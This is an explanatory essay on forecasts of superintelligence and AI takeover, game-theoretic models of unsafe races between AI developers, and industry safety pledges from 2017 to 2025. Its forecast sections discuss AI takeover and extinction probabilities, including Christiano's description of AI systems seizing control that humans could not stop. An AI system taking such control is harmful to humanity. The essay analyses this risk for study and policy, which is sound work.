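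The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* covered the last of these moves, reporting that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected superintelligence in 2034. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and one of the best-known critics of such forecasts, had called the original scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo pointed out that his median had already been later than 2027 when the scenario came out, so the delay was less of a concession to Marcus than it might seem.

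Many others shifted their estimates the same way. The interviewer Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models made early dates popular at the start of 2025, but that by the end of the year people expected a longer wait than they had before those models came out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave his reasons in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, but it didn't happen. He concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough.

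Within months, the estimates were getting earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is an AI that a developer would lay off all its software engineers to keep using.) They now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. The new requirement reflects his judgment, since no benchmark can measure how much ability is enough.

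Greenblatt admits a more specific mistake in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long, and perhaps over 100. That fivefold error equals 2.3 doublings, or nine months at the same pace.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. They felt somewhat more confident in these dates because they had improved their model.

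### November 2026

Three months later METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose predicted dates were the earliest in the group, had been using a model in which a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

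All of them now think that, if developers don't deliberately slow down, a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Such AI would be close to superintelligence as defined earlier, though superintelligence would have to far outperform experts.

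Eli Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI is already speeding up research much more than he had realised. He revises his view strongly towards earlier automation, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in its study and did not see the unredacted version.

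Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz is unimpressed by the surprise at METR's report and asks why people needed it to believe what the companies had been saying for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

He may be right about the overreaction. Because of Anthropic's redactions, nearly everyone who revised a forecast was relying on METR's reading of data they couldn't see. Later that month, OpenAI published more detailed data about itself. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main public one. This weakens the case for using Anthropic's data alone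 to predict when superintelligence will arrive, though it doesn't refute METR's result, since two companies can progress at different speeds.

Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, though he expects much of that risk to come later in the period. By takeover he means that AI systems would run things as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a single person against the US military. In April 2023 he put the chance of takeover at 22%. He now puts it at about even, but the two estimates aren't directly comparable because the new one assumes that developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, but still considers it exceptionally high under realistic policies.

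Tegmark's figure depends on a similar condition, and news reports that omit it present his warning about racing as an unconditional prediction. Irving (2026) attaches no such condition to his 50%, and writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that he isn't claiming precision. He chose a number near the middle because several basic disputes about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

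### The people who run the companies

In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote that AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possibly "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In late 2025 he set OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said the company might totally fail to reach it. Newspapers often mistake such goals for forecasts.

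Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei has made the same prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of their wording, such as "we expect", suggests a probability above 50%, while other wording doesn't. Anthropic could have avoided this ambiguity by giving a percentage. Redwood expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027.

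Musk has moved his predictions of when AI will surpass human intelligence later. In March 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he gave the date as the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. His date for AI that is smarter than all people combined also moved, from 2029 to 2030 or 2031. He has said he roughly agrees with Hinton about the chance that AI ends humanity.

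Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He gave neither a date nor a probability.

### Later dates, and how far apart people really are

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Despite his reputation as a sceptic, he said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and pointed out that this agrees with Altman's estimate of a few thousand days. The two disagree about which technology will get there and about the danger. LeCun dismisses estimates of the probability of extinction as gut feelings.

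Other critics give no percentages. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current AI is "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match people comprehensively. Naam makes a more testable case, calculating that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolating METR's trend yields tasks 33 times as long as those AI completes inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it completes inside Google. If he is right, Kokotajlo's group has been extrapolating from the wrong kind of task.

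Erdil made the case for multi-decade timelines in 2025 but gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. These estimates are closer than their public positions may suggest, because evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not would move Erdil from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds.

Alexander is somewhere between them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it even odds of arriving by 2034. After that, he expects a median of four years until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, but ten years until it does half of knowledge work. So in most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses Einstein at physics while people still run many offices. He puts a quarter of the probability after 2045, partly because he may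 be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

### How much the statements are worth

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 1% or less, but everyone in the table who gives a number for catastrophe says at least 10%. The definitions differ, but journalists have more reason to interview someone who says 50% than someone who says 1%, and people who think the chance is negligible seldom write essays about it. Readers who learn about expert opinion from interviews will therefore probably overestimate how worried experts are.

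The people quoted also influence one another. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and one co-author of its report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. When several of these people revise their forecast dates in the same fortnight after reading the same report, the revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several, though none of this makes their arguments wrong.

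These leaders' commercial interests favor different claims. Investors value a company more if they think it is about to build superintelligence, so Altman, Musk and Amodei have a reason to name early dates. Talk of extinction might also advertise how powerful a product is, but it invites regulation and frightens customers. Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September 2026, while Anthropic was speeding up its own development and preparing to sell shares (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Huang sells the chips that everyone else needs, and gains if people believe that AI is both powerful and harmless. LeCun's company will do better if investors lose faith in language models.

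For independent forecasters, the main risk is to their reputations. Mowshowitz predicts in *AI #194* that if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, people will call everyone who thought it might "discredited". That would be unfair to someone who put the chance at 50%, because events should come later than a well-judged median half the time. Fear of being discredited could still lead cautious people to name later dates than they expect. Alexander admits he chose later numbers than Kokotajlo's partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning he doesn't want to stray too far from what other sensible people think.

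Some people report that private estimates of the risk are worse than public ones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. His claim is hard to check, though Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano also backed the warning.

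In 2024 Hinton said that his own estimate of the risk was above 50%, and that he gives 10% to 20% to take account of people who think it is lower. That is a reasonable way for one person to form an opinion, but anyone who averages his published figure with those people's estimates will count their views twice.

Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed several of these people on his podcast, treats his guests' figures as betting odds rather than model outputs. Christiano likewise describes his own figures as subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind them. Kokotajlo's dates are a partial exception because his group has a model, but he adjusts its parameters and results using his own judgment.

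Comparing these estimates to betting odds is a little generous, because a bookmaker who misjudges the odds loses money, while someone who says 10% but believes 30% loses nothing. Nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction either. It is easier to hold people to predicted dates. By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether Kokotajlo, Amodei and Musk were right, and by spring 2028 whether Turner was, if someone writes down in advance what would count as being right.

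## The first models of an unsafe race, 2013 to 2019

Christiano's and Tegmark's high estimates of disaster are both conditional on developers racing. But a disaster would ruin the developers too, so it is not obvious why they would risk one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early mathematical answer. In its model, teams that fully understand the danger can still end up risking everyone's safety, including their own.

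### Capability minus safety

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

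A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

*μ* measures how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If *μ* is 0.1, a team can overtake any equally careful rival by giving up a tenth of its safety. If *μ* is 10, the gap in ability between two teams is usually too large to close by cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets *μ* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

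Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption the teams are in identical positions, so we can look for a symmetric Nash equilibrium, where all teams choose the same safety level and none would gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs.

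When one team lowers its safety from *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, the result changes only if the team would otherwise have fallen short of its best rival by less than *ε*, which has a probability of about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε* for no benefit, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

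At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives this formula for the teams' level of caution. If all the teams are more cautious than that level, each gains by taking fewer precautions, and if they are less cautious, each gains by taking more.

| Teams (*n*) | Importance of ability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
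|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The two teams in the top row would both prefer a safer race. If both took complete precautions, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that expects its rival to be completely safe does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and so on down to 0.5. When both teams reach that safety level, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, half what it would be if both took complete precautions.

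Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing what would reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favoring technical approaches that offer little reward for taking risks, reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and encouraging teams to merge. When *μ* is 1, halving enmity makes a two-team race safe, but a four-team race would still have a 50% chance of disaster.

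More competitors also make the race riskier in a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, according to UChicago Harris (2026). Firms in this model may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would harm them whether or not they took part. But when there are only a few firms, giving them more resources can make the race safer, because they can then invest in both speed and precautions.

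### Does it help to know who is ahead?

In the 2013 model, better-informed teams take more risks. A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway, and cuts corners on safety if it is weak. The danger in that case is that every team is weak, so whichever one wins has cut corners.

If all the capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap *Δ* between the two best teams. To draw level with a leader at safety *s*, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. Winning would then be worth *s* − *Δ* to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. If the leader is any more careful than that, the runner-up would rather overtake, so the leader lowers its safety to *Δ*/*e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster to stay in front.

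The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| *μ* | *e* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. If teams know their own strength, also knowing their rivals' can raise or lower the risk, depending on the other parameters. Adding competitors usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own strength. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because five teams are less likely than two to be all weak.

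In reality the better team sometimes loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a parameter called decisiveness. A team with a lead of 0.1 in score has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model. Races are usually safer when decisiveness is low, because cutting corners then does little to improve a team's chances. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

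They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built its own in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. They illustrate the opposite danger with the space race, in which two close rivals could see each other's progress. A theory in which information can either help or hurt is hard to refute when there are enough historical cases to choose from, so these examples illustrate the theory more than they test it.

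In both models, each team chooses its safety level once, so knowing about a rival can affect how hard a team competes, but it can't help anyone check that a promise is being kept. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. If the danger is high enough, both can hold back without outside enforcement. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

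This result seems more relevant than the 2013 result to anyone designing an agreement, because companies make safety decisions every month and can respond to each other. The 2013 result still matters where there is no agreement. In that case, publishing a ranking of who is ahead could make close rivals more reckless.

### When safer technology tempts teams to take more risk

Armstrong and colleagues assume a fixed tradeoff between safety and performance. In later models, researchers can improve that tradeoff, and competitors choose how to respond. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* ("SPT" stands for safety-performance tradeoff) explains that competitors may respond by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose a company can release a modest AI with a 10% chance of disaster or a stronger one with a 20% chance, and chooses the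 modest one. A breakthrough then halves both risks. If the company switches to the stronger AI to keep up with its rivals, the risk is still 10%, and the breakthrough has improved only performance.

Modeling Cooperation thinks competition could cancel out the whole benefit of an AI safety breakthrough, but in the model the breakthrough makes things worse overall only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. Similarly, people drive a little faster when they wear seat belts, but seat belts still save lives. This offsetting effect disappears if companies are already building the most powerful AI they can, because they have no stronger option to switch to. Any safety improvement then lowers the risk, so small improvements may do more good among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones.

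Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* to study when a team that is behind will cut corners on safety. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the team is too weak to have much chance, it doesn't cut corners until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the team is not far behind, it cuts corners while still behind, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. By contrast, in the 2013 model with public capabilities, a closer race is always more dangerous.

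*To regulate or not* (2019) replaced the single choice with a race of many rounds, in which unsafe players move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play this kind of game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied.

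In the planned tests, players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, they found that a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by roughly 80 to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns need to be replicated because they were found only after the planned tests showed no effect, and a setback in this game hurt only the player who caused it. Still, the results fit the idea that people cut corners largely because their rivals do.

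### Why the market may not supply enough safety

The mathematical models assume that a winner suffers the full harm of a disaster, or at least can't escape it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, starts from ordinary business incentives instead. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't usually race to skip safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that customers, courts and regulators have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

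They argue that all three pressures are weaker for AI. A hospital buying an AI system can't easily judge how safe it is, and even the developer may not know. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, such as defendants in a court that uses a biased program to predict who will reoffend. Liability law can make a company pay for such harm only up to the value of what it owns. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage will pay at most 5% of it, so it has little financial reason to worry about the rest.

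Regulators could fill the gap, but they would need to understand the technology in detail and keep up with it, and companies can avoid regulation by moving to another country. Askell and colleagues also worry about a sudden leap in capability, because a company that expects to get far ahead of everyone else has less reason to care what its customers think.

Askell and colleagues' argument depends on developers gaining an advantage from being first. They admit this advantage may not exist, so they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, not as a prediction. Later entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and by some accounts they often do better.

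### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Askell and colleagues say that a company cooperates if it keeps its precautions at an acceptable level. It can go on competing for customers, staff and discoveries. Suppose two companies each choose between being careful and cutting corners, with these invented payoffs for the company making the choice:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
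| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 5 or 3 | 1 |

If cutting corners against a careful rival yields 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful yields 4*p* on average, and cutting corners yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1. Cutting corners is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both companies do it and get 1 each instead of 4.

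If cutting corners while the other company is careful has a payoff of 3, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Cutting corners now has an expected payoff of 2*p* + 1, where *p* is the chance that the other company is careful, so being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half. The outcome is stable if both companies are careful or if both cut corners. They need enough trust to reach the better outcome, but nobody has to force them to stay there.

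Anything that makes recklessness less profitable, such as losing customers or the company's fear of its own AI, can turn the first game into the second. Repeating the game can have the same effect. If a company that cheats once loses its rival's cooperation for good, cheating is not worthwhile, even with a payoff of 5, if the chance of another round is at least 25%. But very fast AI progress would leave fewer rounds, and a disaster or a decisive victory would end the game.

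Researchers disagree about which game AI companies are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a belief that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that this is wrong. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that the game depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Two companies with the same technology could therefore believe they are in different games if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%.

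At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. He said "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that too. They could sincerely give these answers in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games everyone does better when all are careful than when none are. Asking whether they would be tempted to carry on after everyone else had stopped would better distinguish the two games.

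### Five conditions that favor cooperation

In general, a company gains by being careful if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Here *a* is the payoff when both are careful, *b* when only this company is, *c* when only the rival is and *d* when neither is. Askell and colleagues derive five conditions from this inequality, one for each letter. The table applies them to the stag hunt above, where a company needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival will be careful. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper.

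| Condition | Change in payoff | Trust then needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | None, but *p* rises | 50% | Companies publish what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | 33% | At Risk Salon events, staff from different companies compare ways of preventing fraud |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% | A maker that kept using lead solder couldn't undercut careful rivals in the EU, which had banned it |
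| Low advantage | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | 33% | A maker of non-standard USB connectors would find that they fit almost nothing |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants |

The nuclear example is only partly voluntary. Askell and colleagues note that the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, works alongside a government regulator that can punish offenders. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program has no such backing, and most observers consider it less successful. The solder example also depends on a legal ban. So some of the best evidence for cooperation between companies comes from industries where it was supported by government regulation.

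Askell and colleagues turn the conditions into four strategies:

- **Correct mistaken beliefs about AI and about rivals.** Researchers who exposed bias in criminal-justice software made more of the field take careless development seriously. Companies may also wrongly believe that their competitors don't care about safety.
- **Work together on shared problems.** Competitors could build common safety benchmarks and datasets, or develop defenses against fake images and video, as long as they stay within antitrust law.
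- **Open up development to outsiders.** In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and gave research partners early access. Other options include paying people to find faults. Openness works best in small steps, since neither side then risks much if the other stops reciprocating.
- **Reward high standards.** Chipmakers could give careful developers early access to their newest chips, or governments could fine careless ones.

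None of these strategies requires a company to slow down more than its own precautions do. They suit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, because better information about rivals can be enough when companies would like to be careful together, but it won't stop a company that would cheat even if it were certain its rival would behave well. Only the fourth strategy directly changes how much a company gains by cheating. Askell and colleagues also concede that real companies can be more or less careful, may cut corners without realizing it, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

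### One winner, one disaster, and safety that always costs speed

More than one AI company has succeeded so far, contrary to the assumption that one team wins everything. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year from competing products, and a company that falls behind with one model can catch up with the next. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead with no finish line. Such a race still rewards speed, but losing does less damage and companies have more chances to retaliate or rebuild trust. The assumption would fit much better if AI began to improve itself so quickly that rivals could never close a lead of a few months.

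Companies might develop AI too fast even without a prize for coming first, because each bears only some of the danger it creates for all of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative inputs to model three companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that beats experts in every field. They take 18 months when racing, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. Part of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and part from each company's limited share of the danger. In the model, ending the contest alone, by sharing the prize, would remove more than 90% of the extra risk from racing if full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% of it if the chance is 25%.

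The assumption that there can be only one disaster, and that only the winner can cause it, also fits today's AI industry poorly. Several companies run powerful models at the same time and replace them every few months. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 27%. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome and find that every team takes less care, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. On the other hand, the 2013 model leaves out accidents that people survive and learn from, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

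Not every safety precaution slows a developer down. Christiano and others developed the training method behind ChatGPT partly as safety research, and it made language models far more useful to customers. Companies that sell AI agents also need them to follow instructions and not delete a client's files, so they would pay for some safety work even without rivals or regulators. They have much less commercial reason to delay a finished model for months of testing, or to reserve scarce chips for studying dangers that no customer has met. The subtraction in *c* − *s* is a poor description of the safety work that customers want, but it fits these other precautions well, and they are the ones for which companies would need an agreement.

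## Pledges and joint work among developers, 2017 to 2025

A company that wants to be careful needs some reason to believe its rivals will be careful too. Since 2017, AI developers have offered one another shared principles and public promises, although some of the promises were too vague to break. Eventually, they also tested each other's models.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 about 150 people met for five days at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to make AI beneficial. They included Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, according to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director also attended. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting, had drafted a list of principles from earlier reports and a survey of attendees. Small groups revised the list, and everyone then voted on each version. At least 90% of participants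 supported each of the 23 principles in the final list, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concerns racing: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't specify the standards, and hardly any existed in 2017. It also doesn't assign anyone to judge whether a team has cut corners.

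A 90% threshold favors wording that few people object to, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signer would give up. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed despite his concern that one principle implied superhuman AI was coming very soon. The principles did record that people from rival organisations thought cutting corners would be bad. Askell and colleagues later recommended putting such agreement on record as a first step. The principles did not change the rewards for being first, which *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) lists as money, prestige and market power.

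### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes much further. It promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI would break this promise if it continued to compete, but it decides for itself whether the rival is careful and close enough to AGI. The charter's example of close enough is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also decides what help to give, in "case-by-case agreements".

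That trigger has arguably come up once. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast Nobel-level AI by early 2027. Taken literally, this meant that a rival with a safety mission was claiming a better-than-even chance of something like AGI within two years. OpenAI kept competing. This did not necessarily break its promise, because OpenAI could have doubted the forecast, doubted Anthropic's values or thought itself equally close.

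The most important of these exceptions is when two projects are equally close to AGI. OpenAI promised to help only a project that gets close "before we do", so the clause is useful when another project has a clear lead. In the 2013 race model with public capabilities, the danger is greatest when two teams are level, and in that case the clause requires neither to step aside. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which makes it less likely to ever fall far enough behind for the clause to apply.

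Still, the promise could do some good if rivals believed it. In the same model, a leader cuts corners only for fear of a hostile runner-up, so it can take every precaution if the runner-up doesn't mind who wins. A company can also make the promise without other developers' agreement. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The company's 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*), but the clause is still on the charter page.

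### The request for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers couldn't arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

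OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter said that this point had come. Of all the proposals here, the pause was the one whose breach would have been easiest to recognise, since a developer would break it by training a model more powerful than GPT-4, though the letter included no way to measure "more powerful" or to inspect anyone's computers. The frontier developers never agreed to the pause. Six months after the letter, work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

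OpenAI did roughly what the letter asked. In April 2023 Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told the US Senate that the company had no plans to start within six months. Marcus points out in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that the letter had proposed pausing essentially only a successor to GPT-4.

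Altman gave the Senate no reason for the lull, and he spoke only for OpenAI. Rivals couldn't verify his statement or count on the lull continuing, and the labs didn't use the time to write shared rules. OpenAI may have paused only because it wasn't ready to train its next model, in which case the lull doesn't show that it would hold off once it was ready.

Max Tegmark, who helped lead the campaign, said he had never expected an immediate pause. In Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he says he mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He credits the letter with Senate hearings and a wider public debate. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Tegmark's evidence is mostly that the hearings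 and debate followed the letter, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 would probably have alarmed politicians anyway.

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what they promised:

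- test models by having insiders and outsiders attack them ("red-teaming")
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what new models can and can't do
- do research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

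None of this requires a company to slow down. The red-teaming commitment comes closest, but it sets no minimum testing time and specifies no result that would block a release. The July commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful than any yet released, so they would not have applied to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best model.

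Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task". The White House presented them as a first step towards binding rules.

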